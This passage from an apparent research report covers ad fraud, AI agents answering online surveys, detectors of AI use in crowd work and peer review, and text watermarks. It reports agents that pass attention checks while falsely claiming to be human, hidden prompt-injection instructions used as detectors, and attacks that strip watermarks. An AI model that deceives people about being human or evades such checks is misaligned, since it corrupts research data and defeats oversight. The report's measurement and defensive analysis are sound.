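According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, the operators of 3ve (pronounced "Eve") used malware to control more than 1.7 million computers belonging to ordinary people and businesses, and loaded ads in hidden browsers without the owners noticing. Because these were real people's computers, the operators did not need to forge home internet addresses. They also checked whether security companies had flagged each computer. This resembles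 training against a detector, except that the operators made the adjustments themselves.

Law enforcement, rather than a better filter, shut down 3ve. Malaysian police arrested one of its leaders in October 2018. With help from Google and the detection firm White Ops (now HUMAN Security), the FBI then searched 89 servers and took control of the internet domains that directed the infected computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Kazakh Cybercriminals Plead Guilty in Global Digital Advertising Fraud* reports that the two main operators in custody later pleaded guilty. Methbot had stopped almost two years before the arrests. A jury convicted Zhukov in 2021.

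Detection still mattered, because private companies supplied much of the evidence. But investigators had to identify an operation and the people behind it, which is a different task from classifying individual ad impressions.

### ads.txt: checking the seller instead of the visitor

Both schemes relied on fake web pages. IAB Tech Lab (2017), the advertising industry's technical standards body, introduced a remedy that doesn't require anyone to recognize a bot. A publisher posts a public file called ads.txt on its website, listing the companies that may sell its ad space. A buyer offered space in *The New York Times* checks the newspaper's file and declines if the seller isn't listed.

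This check doesn't depend on how the bots behave. Zhukov could program a server to scroll like a person, but he couldn't add his company to a file on the newspaper's website without breaking into the site. IAB Tech Lab's *Ads.txt 1.1 Implementation Guide* (2022) credits ads.txt with reducing such counterfeiting and the unauthorized sale of ad space. IAB Tech Lab created ads.txt and is assessing its own work, but the reasoning is sound. Later standards extended the idea to the intermediaries between publisher and buyer, and Google's *Authorized Digital Sellers* describes a version for mobile apps and internet-connected televisions.

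The file helps only if publishers post it and buyers check it. 3ve was still running 17 months after the file's launch, and White Ops counted more than 10,000 counterfeit websites in the scheme. Two kinds of fraud would still work even if every publisher and buyer used the file. A fraudster can open a real website, list himself as its authorized seller and send bots there. Bots can also visit a real newspaper's website, and its authorized seller then charges for those visits.

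A labeling company could likewise sign its deliveries cryptographically so that nobody else could sell labels in its name, but the signature would not show whether its workers had used a chatbot.

### The bots that verification firms missed

In March 2025 Adalytics, a company that analyzes advertising data, published *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a report about bots on genuine websites. It uses records of visits by three bots that crawl the web for research or security and don't try to earn ad money. One, HTTP Archive, names itself in its user agent and has been on the industry's list since 2013. Another, URLScan, looks for malicious websites and doesn't identify itself.

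A tool that IAS provides to publishers labeled declared bots as human in 17% of their visits and undeclared bots as human in 77%. Sometimes it labeled the same page view as both human and bot. Adalytics also found that some US Navy ads went to declared bots, although the ads' code indicated that the Navy was using a bot-avoidance service from IAS's competitor DoubleVerify.

The firms replied that showing an ad to a bot is not the same as charging an advertiser for it. In *Key Takeaways from DV's Response to Adalytics' March 28 GIVT Report*, DoubleVerify reviewed the 115 examples in Adalytics' report. It found no trace of its own measurement in 62, and another 10 were too old to check. In the remaining 43, it had identified the bot after the ad appeared and excluded the impression from the bill. It added that more than 90% of the examples involved URLScan, which isn't a declared bot. IAS replied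 that its publisher tool isn't designed to block ads.

The Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) mostly supports the firms. HUMAN, for instance, only advises the platforms that run the auctions, and those platforms decide whether to show the ad. But the Council says it had never audited the IAS publisher tool.

These replies are fairly convincing about DoubleVerify's bills, though they depend on records that outsiders can't inspect, and Adalytics maintains that some advertisers' invoices did include declared bots. The replies don't explain the 17%. A tool's not blocking ads can explain why the ads appeared, but not why a bot that identified itself as a bot was labeled human.

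In AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?*, industry insiders suggest several reasons for the misses. The auction platforms may not pass on the user agent. A former IAS employee claims to have seen the company run its bot detection on only half of its traffic. Firms may also be afraid of blocking people who use virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a home computer appear to be in a data center. But HTTP Archive doesn't share addresses with VPNs, so that fear would not justify missing its bot.

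Adalytics tested the filters only on bots, so its data can show how many they miss but not how many people they wrongly flag.

Filtering sometimes failed even after a bot was correctly detected. In February 2023, URLScan's bot visited a quilting blog and received an ad for the Grand Ole Opry even though the IAS tool had labeled it a bot. Similarly, preference labels from suspicious workers could easily end up in training data if the team that flags those workers doesn't tell the team that trains the reward model.

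### Why the totals are in dispute

Estimates of the total cost of ad fraud are hard to reconcile. BuzzFeed News put it at $19 billion for 2018. Figures collected by Adalytics include a forecast of $100 billion a year by 2023 and another of more than $50 billion by 2025. Prosecutors attributed about $36 million in losses to Methbot and 3ve combined.

Even for a single scheme, published figures can differ widely. The Justice Department put the total losses from Methbot at just over $7 million, while MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* reports that it sold $3 million to $5 million of ads per day. At that rate, its sales would have exceeded the Justice Department's figure within three days.

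Most of those who publish fraud figures have something to sell. A verification firm benefits if advertisers believe that fraud is enormous and that its own customers see very little of it. Adalytics sells a competing service. DoubleVerify sued it over the report, and in April 2026 a federal court let most of the case proceed (Tushnet, 2026, *Despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*). The court considered whether DoubleVerify's allegations were sufficient for a lawsuit, not whether they were true. DoubleVerify's ownership may complicate matters further, since Nielsen, which dominates the measurement of US television audiences, agreed in August to buy it for about $2.15 billion (PPC Land, 2026).

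An honest measurer would still have a problem, because a detector can't count what it misses. If *b* is the true share of fraudulent impressions, the share that a detector flags is

*q* = *b* × *TPR* + (1 − *b*) × *FPR*, so *b* = (*q* − *FPR*) / (*TPR* − *FPR*).

DoubleVerify's recent fraud rates, as reported by PPC Land, range from 0.2% on the mobile web in Europe, the Middle East and Africa to 0.9% on desktop computers in North America. If a detector flags 0.9% of all impressions and wrongly flags 0.1% of human ones, the true fraud rate is about 0.9% if it catches 90% of the fraud, but 4% if it catches only 20%. If it instead wrongly flags 0.9% of human impressions, there may be no fraud.

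In the same report, measured fraud in North America fell by 41% within a year. Fraud may have become less common, or more of it may have gone undetected. Any published estimate of how many survey answers or peer reviews come from AI has the same weakness, unless the researchers know their detector's error rates on the kind of AI people are using.

### AI agents with real customers behind them

AI has increased automated traffic, but not necessarily fraud. DoubleVerify (2025) reported that general invalid traffic rose 86% in the second half of 2024 compared with a year earlier, and linked 16% of it to the bots of legitimate AI tools, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. In more recent tests on media without DoubleVerify's protection, AI bots produced 15% of the clicks. In some individual studies, a click was ten times more likely to come from a bot than from a person. DoubleVerify acknowledges that not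 all of these bots are fraudulent. Akamai's *Fraud and Abuse Report 2025* (2025) criticizes AI assistants that act like human visitors and distort publishers' statistics while generating "zero value".

An automated click may be worth nothing to the publisher, but it can still be worth something to the advertiser. Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to find running shoes, and it clicks on a shop's ad and buys a pair. The click is invalid by the usual definition because the visitor was a program, but the shop has still made a sale. If the assistant had only loaded a page with a car ad that no person saw, the car company would have good reason not to pay. A filter that sorts visitors into humans and bots gets one of these cases wrong whichever way it classifies the assistant.

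The Council's standard requires companies to try to count a person's own browsing on an infected computer while discarding the malware's activity. An AI assistant's activity is harder to separate from a person's because the assistant may act for her in the same browser, minutes after she has used it herself.

Ratings are simpler in one respect, because an AI assistant can buy shoes for someone but can't form her opinion of them. Unless she has told it what she thinks of the shoes, a five-star review it writes isn't her opinion, even if she authorized the review.

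### When cheating pays

No filter catches everything, but it may not have to. What matters to a cheat is the average profit. If the reward for a task is *r*, cheating costs *c*, the chance of detection is *d*, and someone who is caught loses the reward and a further amount *F*, cheating pays as long as

(1 − *d*)*r* − *c* − *dF* > 0.

Solving for *d* gives the detection rate at which the profit disappears:

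*d* = (*r* − *c*) / (*r* + *F*).

If a survey pays $1.50 and an AI agent can complete it for $0.05 (roughly the cost in Sean Westwood's survey experiment), a platform that only withholds payment must catch 96.7% of the agent's submissions to make cheating unprofitable. If the platform can also take $10 from anyone it catches, 12.6% is enough. At that rate, the agent gets through about seven surveys on average before the platform catches it, earning about $10 after costs, and then loses $10.

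Penalties can therefore make up for weak detection, but they also hurt honest workers. The last column shows an honest worker's average loss per survey if the detector wrongly flags 1% of human submissions.

| Further loss when caught (*F*) | Detection rate needed | Honest worker's average loss per survey |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 96.7% | 1.5 cents |
| $2 | 41.4% | 3.5 cents |
| $10 | 12.6% | 11.5 cents |
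| $50 | 2.8% | 51.5 cents |

The averages don't show how unevenly the losses fall. If errors are independent, a worker who honestly completes 100 surveys has a 63% chance of at least one false accusation, and with a $10 penalty each accusation costs her $11.50. A worker whose answers naturally resemble an AI's would lose much more, and a $50 penalty might drive her off the platform before it deterred real cheats. Severe penalties need a very low false positive rate and a working appeal. The Media Rating Council requires an appeal procedure for publishers whose traffic a filter rejects, but not for individual visitors.

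A penalty also can't exceed the cost of starting again. If a banned worker can buy a new account for 50 cents and has already withdrawn her earnings, *F* is 50 cents, and the platform has to catch 72.5% of cheating. The platform can raise *F* by holding back pay for a few weeks or giving new accounts only small jobs, but both measures would also affect honest newcomers.

Advertisers lost about $29 million to 3ve, a scheme that used 1.7 million infected computers. That is around $17 per computer over almost three years, so a filter that blocked one computer did very little damage to the operators, who had plenty of others to replace it. The arrests hurt them much more. The U.S. Department of Justice eventually recovered over $15 million of the proceeds from Swiss bank accounts. Zhukov had to forfeit $3.8 million, less than the $4.8 million he had pocketed, so his main penalty was ten years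 in prison. But such cases are rare, and survey platforms can't impose prison sentences.

Detection can also deter cheats by making evasion expensive. The system that Dhingra and Pruthi built to get past Pangram cost up to 30 times as much per query as ordinary AI text. If passing as human raised the cost of completing a survey by the same factor, from 5 cents to $1.50, it would use up the entire reward. But evasion is probably much cheaper for multiple-choice answers, and the reward for manipulating a leaderboard is far more than $1.50.

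Peer review is better suited to deterrence because a reviewer can't easily replace her professional identity. If she values the time a chatbot saves her at $300 and would lose a paper worth $10,000 to her if caught, anything more than a 3% chance of detection outweighs the benefit of cheating. But the risk can deter her only if she knows about it before she writes the review, and an honest colleague who was falsely accused would lose just as much.

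## AI use measured in surveys, crowd work and peer review

Survey researchers have argued over the past year about whether AI systems are filling in their questionnaires. Some have shown that an AI agent can easily pass the usual checks, while others have searched survey platforms for such agents and found few. Both findings can be true, because a way of cheating can work without many people using it. But most counts of AI answers rely on a detector, so they leave out any answers it misses.

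### What a synthetic respondent can do

An attention check is a survey question with an obvious correct answer, such as an instruction to select "disagree" on a particular line. Researchers use these questions to catch people who click without reading. LLMs read the questions, so the checks are a poor defense against them.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, gave 20 standard attention checks to an AI agent 300 times, each time with a new persona. The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 answers, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also claimed to be human every time it was asked. It declined tasks that are easy for an LLM but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution, 97.7% of the time. Less advanced models can also pass attention checks. Panda and colleagues tested three open models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters,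 and all three passed every attention check in a mock survey.

Westwood's agent can imitate human typing and mouse movements, but he left this out for most of the data to save time, so the 99.8% result covers only the agent's answers. He also had no human comparison group, and the agent knew 74.8% of US state capitals, which he calls unrealistically high. When Dgani and colleagues later compared its answers to questions about cognitive bias with those of real people, their classifier could easily tell them apart. The experiment therefore shows that attention checks fail against AI, but it doesn't show that the agent is indistinguishable from a person.

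Westwood also calculated how many fake respondents would have changed the result of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 per poll would have put the other candidate ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have made that lead larger than the margin of error. These numbers are small mainly because the race was close. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average, so a lead of one percentage point was 16 people. A manipulator would also need accounts on the right survey panel, and the pollster would have to select them. Westwood thinks that polls that recruit people by random phone number or postal address are probably immune.

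AI answers can distort an experiment even when nobody intends them to. Westwood gave his agent a well-known study of whether people are less willing to support a military strike on a democracy than on a non-democracy. In a replication with human participants, support for a strike was about 10 points lower when the target was a democracy, compared with 34 points lower among the simulated respondents. The agent could usually infer the hypothesis, and Westwood suggests that it answered accordingly. The larger gap may also simply reflect stereotypes about democracies, but either way the answers would exaggerate the effect the researcher expected.

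### Looking for agents on survey platforms

For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. Their main detector, developed by Prolific, automatically checked each respondent's browser environment. It flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and at most 1% everywhere else. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports totals of about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk and fewer than 1% of about 4,800 from the other sources.

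Even the flagged responses probably didn't come from LLMs. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, but when the researchers gave three chatbots the same survey, the chatbots outperformed people on nearly every measure. Old-fashioned scripts that click through surveys are a more likely source. Gordon and colleagues conclude that differences in quality among human respondents are a much bigger problem than AI agents.

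Westwood turned down an invitation to collaborate on the study. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific, which funded it, has a financial stake in the outcome, and that nobody can verify the results because outside researchers can't access the detector. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it.

Both objections are fair, although neither shows that the result is wrong. In a validation test, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With a sample that small, its true false positive rate could be as high as 2.4%. False positives can hardly explain a finding of under 1%, but missed agents could, and the validation covered only five agents, one of them built by Prolific. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon invited Westwood to run his agent against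 the detector. Such a test would be more informative than further argument, but nobody seems to have published one.

The argument has continued in preprints and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), where Westwood's paper appeared. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) extended the warning to psychology experiments. They suspected bots in one of their Prolific datasets because of its unusual response times. In a reply, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov compared their data with data from a similar offline task and found the suspicion unfounded. Van der Stigchel and colleagues conceded the point in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but kept the warning and posted videos of bots performing three typical experiments.

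Researchers have been too quick to blame bots for bad responses. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a 2022 paper concluded that people had supplied less than 3% of the responses in its sample. Later papers attributed most of the bad responses to people.

Westwood and a colleague, Samuel Frederick, then argued in PNAS that AI contamination is "real and substantial", based on typing speed and pasting on one platform. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this debate confuses three things: people who get help from an LLM with some answers, people who send an agent to complete a survey, and agents that live on a platform for months without human involvement. PNAS rejected their letter in May, and they published it themselves. (Two of the five authors have ties to Prolific.)

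The distinction is useful because an agent that passes one survey would still have to build up a credible account. But a worker with years of honest history can hand her account to an agent, so the agent doesn't have to build one. The letter's complaint that Westwood withheld his code is only partly right, because he published the code that generates the answers but not the scripts that submit them.

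### An independent test with a human baseline

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, answered some of these objections. They work at universities, describe their tests openly, and had 211 people take the survey in person to find out how often the tests wrongly flag humans. They started with 12 tests. Some caught almost no agents, and others were so hard that more than 16% of people failed them. Five were useful:

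- **Typing metrics** look for unusually fast or even typing, too few keystrokes for the length of the answer, and suspicious pasting.
- **A multipart reverse shibboleth** is a set of tasks that LLMs find easy and people find hard.
- **Two prompt injections** are instructions in transparent text, which an agent can read and a person can't see.
- **reCAPTCHA v3** is the risk score that many websites use.

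The table shows how many respondents failed the best single test and how many failed at least one of the five.

| Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
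| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate isn't significantly different from that of the people tested in person. Most of the other rates are far above the 1% that Gordon and colleagues found, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues' tests also catch people who paste an answer or look one up. The two studies agree that MTurk is much worse than the rest. (Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers at the end of July 2026.)

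The researchers also asked independent experts to build agents that could pass as human. Six experts who knew nothing about the survey all failed. A seventh knew every test and could try the agent on the survey as often as needed. The tests never caught that agent, although its designer did not try to get past reCAPTCHA. This setup is close to the fourth level of opponent, a generator trained against the detector, except that a designer adjusted the agent with the help of an AI coding tool.

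The successful agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money this way, which is true at that price, but someone who wants to change a poll doesn't need to make money. At $6.23 each, the 52 fake respondents in Westwood's least favorable case would cost about $324, plus the cost of getting the accounts.

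When flagged respondents were removed, the average MTurk rating of how ethical it is to use AI for surveys fell from 2.33 to 1.22, which is not significantly different from the average among people tested in person. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that AI answers can distort a survey. But people who use AI for surveys presumably think it's more acceptable than other people do, so the filter may also have removed some sincere opinions.

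### Watching workers use ChatGPT

Sehgal and colleagues looked for AI use in workers' ChatGPT histories instead of trying to recognize AI answers. They recruited 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories for an earlier study. These workers also supplied their Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers used an LLM to check whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the answer in each exchange that took place while a worker had a study open.

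It had done so in 7,100 submissions, or 1.0%. The LLM agreed with a human annotator on 88% of a sample of 100, but its errors could have little effect on the overall rate. Workers sent ChatGPT a message of any kind during only 1.76% of submissions, so the rate would be below 2% even if every message had been a request for help. The rate did not increase over more than three years, even though chatbots improved greatly.

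Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, 21 workers (5%) accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, more than 200 each. Without them, the rate would have been 0.4%. This concentration helps detectors that examine a worker's whole history, because the workers with the most assisted submissions also leave the most evidence.

Bounded responses appeared in 52.6% of assisted submissions, and 55.1% involved something personal or subjective, such as an attitude or preference, which researchers need to get from a person.

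Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of the others. They paid for all 60 assisted submissions to studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI, so a worker who used ChatGPT had little reason to fear losing her pay. The researchers may still have noticed some of the AI use. Researchers on Prolific hardly ever reject anyone, and some may have paid for a suspicious answer and then left it out of the analysis.

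The study has several limits:

- It covers only ChatGPT, and 76.5% of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month.
- Everyone in it used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the rate compared with Prolific as a whole.
- The workers chose to share their records. Someone who cheats constantly might refuse, although those who declined the second request used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed.
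- The researchers saw what ChatGPT wrote, not what the worker submitted.
- Prolific is among the best platforms, so the 1% says little about MTurk.

The first and third limits could hide a lot of AI use, while the second makes the estimate too high, so nobody knows whether the true rate on Prolific is above or below 1%. But a great deal of use would have to be hidden for the rate to reach the 30% or more that some studies report. Those studies often measure something else, such as the share of people who have ever used AI, or its use on one task where people are tempted to use it.

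Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI on a study. Others took part in a list experiment, in which they reported only how many statements on a list were true, and some lists included a statement about using AI on a study. Comparing the counts from lists with and without that statement gave an estimate of 14.2%. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had used it on a study, as among the observed workers, the total would be at least 43%. The observed workers may have had more experience and therefore more opportunities to use AI. Still, the gap is so large that self-reports of AI use look unreliable even when anonymous.

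### Keystrokes and pasting

Most people who use a chatbot to answer a survey paste its answer into the form. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded the keystrokes, pasted text and tab switches of 250 people who took a survey about drones. A single copy or paste is weak evidence of AI use, since 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once. Xu and Malkin therefore flagged people who both copied a passage from the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, or who pasted something into every open question. One participant pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", a button label in the chatbot's interface, and then deleted those words.

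In the basic version of the survey, these rules and a direct question about AI use flagged 8% of participants on Prolific (only four of 50) and 83.7% on MTurk. Nobody knows which flags were correct, but the flagged answers did look different. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, most often Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153. Flagged participants also did worse on a reading comprehension question that every chatbot answered correctly, probably because they used AI only for the open questions and clicked through the rest. Comprehension checks are therefore still useful against careless people, though they don't stop agents.

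Looser rules for identifying AI use can produce high estimates. Rilla and colleagues reported "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45% of submissions in their lab. Xu and Malkin describe the same figure as the share of people who copied or pasted text, which is at best an upper limit on AI use.

Blocking copy and paste isn't a good way to prevent AI use. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used an LLM, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Asking people not to use AI seemed to work better on Prolific, where none of the 50 participants who received this request were flagged.

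Prolific offers researchers a similar check, based on 15 behaviors, at no extra cost. The company says 98.7% of the check's flags are correct and 0.6% of honest answers are wrongly flagged (Prolific's *Authenticity checks*). The first figure depends on the share of AI answers in the company's test. If AI had helped with only 1% of 10,000 answers, the check would wrongly flag about 59 honest answers and catch at most 100 assisted ones, so at most 63% of its flags would be correct.

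Keystroke tests miss anyone who reads a chatbot's answer and types it out. Few people would do this for a long answer, because retyping it takes about as long as writing one. But entering a chatbot's answer on a rating scale takes one click and leaves no keystrokes to examine. Prolific's check works only on free-text questions (*Introducing authenticity checks*), so it doesn't cover the bounded responses that Sehgal and colleagues found in about half of assisted submissions.

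### Patterns across a whole questionnaire

A respondent's answers can look suspicious as a set even when each one looks human. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) took three surveys from before ChatGPT, whose answers were certainly human, and had AI agents complete them while imitating particular respondents. The agents answered more of the optional questions than people did, and their answers were more uniform in length. On a survey of PhD students, a typical agent's shortest answer was six words, compared with two for a typical person.

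Their detector uses four measurements: the length of the shortest answer, the variation in length, how closely answers stick to the question, and the number of questions answered. It compares each with the answers of a few people known to be human, five by default. For a measurement *x*, let *M* be the median among those people and *D* the median distance from *M*. The score is

largest value of ±(*x* − *M*) / *D* over the four measurements,

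where the sign is positive for measurements that tend to be higher in AI answers and negative for those that tend to be lower. Taking the largest value means that a respondent who looks human in three ways and very odd in the fourth still gets a high score.

This raised the average AUROC to 0.75, from 0.61 for the best existing text detectors, but that is still not enough to act on. With 5% of people wrongly flagged, the detector catches 27.7% of the agents. With 1% wrongly flagged, it catches 15.5%, and if 1% of respondents were agents, only about one flag in seven would be correct. The AUROC fell to 0.66 when the researchers prompted the agents to suppress some of these habits, and to about the same level when they removed half of the open questions.

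The detector requires several written answers from each person, so it doesn't work on surveys that contain only ratings. For those surveys, the best available evidence still comes from questions like the ones Dgani and colleagues chose because people and LLMs answer them differently.

### Estimating AI use in peer reviews

A conference can estimate how much of its reviewing AI did without deciding who used it. Suppose that the word "commendable" appears in 2% of human reviews and 20% of AI ones. If AI wrote a share *α* of this year's reviews, then

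share containing the word = (1 − *α*) × 2% + *α* × 20%.

If 5.6% of this year's reviews contain the word, *α* is (5.6 − 2) / (20 − 2), or 20%. The word is weak evidence about any single review, because many people use it and most AI reviews don't contain it. But across 10,000 reviews, the estimate would be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points if the word's assumed rates of 2% in human reviews and 20% in AI reviews are right.

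Liang, Izzo and colleagues introduced this approach to peer review in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024). They used many words and chose the *α* that made the collection of reviews most probable. They took the human word frequencies from reviews written before ChatGPT and the AI frequencies from reviews they had an LLM write. They estimated that LLMs had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024.

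Later figures are higher, though they come from different methods. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that the detection company Pangram had classified about 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026, written that autumn, as fully AI-generated. Pangram labels each review separately, so its figure depends on its error rates rather than on word frequencies.

Two estimates of LLM use under ICML 2026's ban differ widely. Hidden instructions exposed it in 1.5% of reviews, while 22.5% of reviewers admitted to it in the anonymous survey. The first figure counts reviews and the second counts reviewers, so someone who used an LLM for one review out of three counts fully in the survey. That can explain only a factor of about three in a 15-fold gap. The hidden instructions must have missed most of the LLM use, unless the people who answered the survey were very unusual. If reviewers under-report as much as Prolific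 workers seem to, the gap is even wider.

Reviewers who disguise their AI use make these estimates too low. Suppose that AI wrote 20% of the reviews, but half of those came from systems that use "commendable" exactly as often as people do. The word would appear in 3.8% of all reviews, and the formula would give 10% because it would count the disguised half as human. If those systems instead avoided the word completely, it would appear in only 3.6% of reviews, and the estimate would fall to 8.9%, below the 10% that were undisguised AI reviews. Systems that avoid the word can therefore also hide some of the AI use that other reviewers didn't disguise.

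The problem with measuring ad fraud also affects any count based on a detector, including those by Gordon and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. Correcting for the detector's known error rates doesn't solve it, because those rates come from tests on AI that somebody has already recognized.

Other errors make the estimate too high. People pick up words from chatbots, so the word frequencies for human writing go out of date. If human reviewers now used "commendable" in 3% of their reviews instead of 2%, the formula would give an estimate of 5.6% AI use at a conference with none. There is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel out.

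Sehgal and colleagues' estimate doesn't have this weakness, because they observed workers asking ChatGPT for answers and could count AI use even when the answers looked human. Nobody seems to have done the same for peer review, which would require reviewers to share their chat histories.

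## Watermarks and hidden instructions in review material

Estimates of AI use in peer review rely on words that chatbots happen to overuse, and those words change over time. A watermark is a more dependable clue because someone adds it deliberately. An AI company can add one to the text its model writes, or a conference can hide an instruction in a paper and check the reviews for signs that an AI followed it.

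### How a text watermark works

An LLM writes one token at a time, and often several tokens would do about equally well. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, describe a widely used watermark called KGW that takes advantage of this freedom. In outline:

1. The AI company chooses a secret key.
2. Before each token, a program combines the key with the last few tokens to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The split looks random to anyone without the key.
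3. The model slightly raises the probability of the green tokens.
4. To test a text, the company uses the key to recreate the lists and counts the green tokens.

Detecting a watermark requires a reasonably long text. If the lists are equally long, about half the tokens in text written without the key are green. If the watermark raises this to 65%, a 200-token review would have about 130 green tokens instead of 100, and fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts of that length would have that many by chance. A 25-token comment would have about 16, which 11% of unmarked comments would match or exceed.

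The company can calculate the false positive rate because the randomness comes from the key, not from how people write. A student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's is no more likely than anyone else to use green tokens. This avoids the problem Garland found with ordinary text detectors.

The disadvantage is that the AI company has to cooperate. Most watermarks require control over the model while it writes, according to *SemTrace* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), so a conference can't add one to a review from somebody else's chatbot. The company has to add it, and then either share the key or check texts on request. Some companies may be willing, since *IntraGuard* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) mentions a text watermark for Anthropic's Claude.

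Open-weight models are a gap in any watermarking system. Their developers publish the parameters, so people can run the models on their own computers without the watermarking step. Even if every commercial chatbot watermarked its text, a worker could still get unmarked text from an open model. The open model wouldn't have to be the best available, since a short comment on two chatbot answers is not very hard to write.

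### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark survives only certain kinds of changes, and at a minimum it survives copying and pasting. A strong one survives anything that an attacker with limited computing power can do without making the output noticeably worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under three assumptions:

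1. The attacker can judge how good any output is as a response to the prompt.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving the quality.
3. These changes mix well. If the attacker makes enough of them and rejects any that lower the quality, the result no longer depends on the original response.

Under these assumptions, an attacker can efficiently turn a watermarked response into one that is at least as good and almost certainly unmarked. The attacker doesn't need the key or any information about how the watermark works.

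The proof is that after enough changes, the response is independent of the key, so the detector is no more likely to flag it than any other text written without the key. If the watermark's false positive rate is ε, the response escapes detection with a probability close to 1 − ε. The low false positive rate that makes watermarks attractive therefore also makes the attack likely to succeed. The new response doesn't have to keep the old one's meaning. To remove the watermark from an essay, for example, an attacker only needs an essay that would get the same grade.

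Zhang, Edelman and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that checking work is usually easier than producing it. They defend the other two by arguing that a watermark only works when there are many good responses to choose from, and they think a series of small changes can usually turn one of these responses into another. They also tested an attack on three watermarks for Llama 2. On average, the attack lowered detection scores below the usual threshold for a 5% false positive rate, and GPT-4 judged the original texts only slightly better.

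The theorem does not cover people who paste a chatbot's answer without changing it, since even a weak watermark would catch them. It also doesn't give the number of changes an attacker needs in practice.

### Testing the assumptions

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether the assumptions hold for real attacks. They used three watermarks and seven ways of changing a text, from replacing single words to rewriting the whole document.

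To test mixing, they took two responses to the same prompt, changed one between 100 and 1,000 times, and asked an LLM which response the changed text came from. If the changes had mixed well, the LLM would have had to guess. One model identified the original in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models identified it in the rest.

In a test of automated judges of text quality, people compared 795 altered texts with the originals, and the judges were scored on how well they predicted the human verdicts. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned for the task, reached an F1 of 77.4%. An attack relies on hundreds of such judgments, so errors can add up.

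On average, the attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time. Human reviewers judged about 60% of the altered texts they checked to be worse than the originals. The success rate fell to 10.5% when counting only removals that preserved quality.

This shows that the theorem's assumptions didn't hold for these attacks, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which applies only when they do. An attack can also succeed without passing the mixing test. A story can lose most of its green tokens and still have a recognizable plot, and the attacks did remove some watermarks even though every text remained traceable.

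The 10.5% average also understates the threat, because an attacker would choose the best method instead of trying all seven equally often. The best method for each of the three watermarks removed it without loss of quality about 18%, 23% and 49% of the time. These figures are rough, because the ten volunteers who judged quality saw at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and method. With access to the detector, attackers could also have stopped when its score was lowest, which would have raised the average removal rate before human review from 26% to 36%.

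Zhang, Edelman and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. The judges that performed poorly here date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones might do better. Quality also matters less in a feedback channel than in an essay, because few people will notice if a reviewer's comment gets slightly worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues note that someone with an equally good unmarked model doesn't need to remove a watermark.

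### Why scores are poor carriers

A watermark needs freedom of choice, which entropy measures in bits:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

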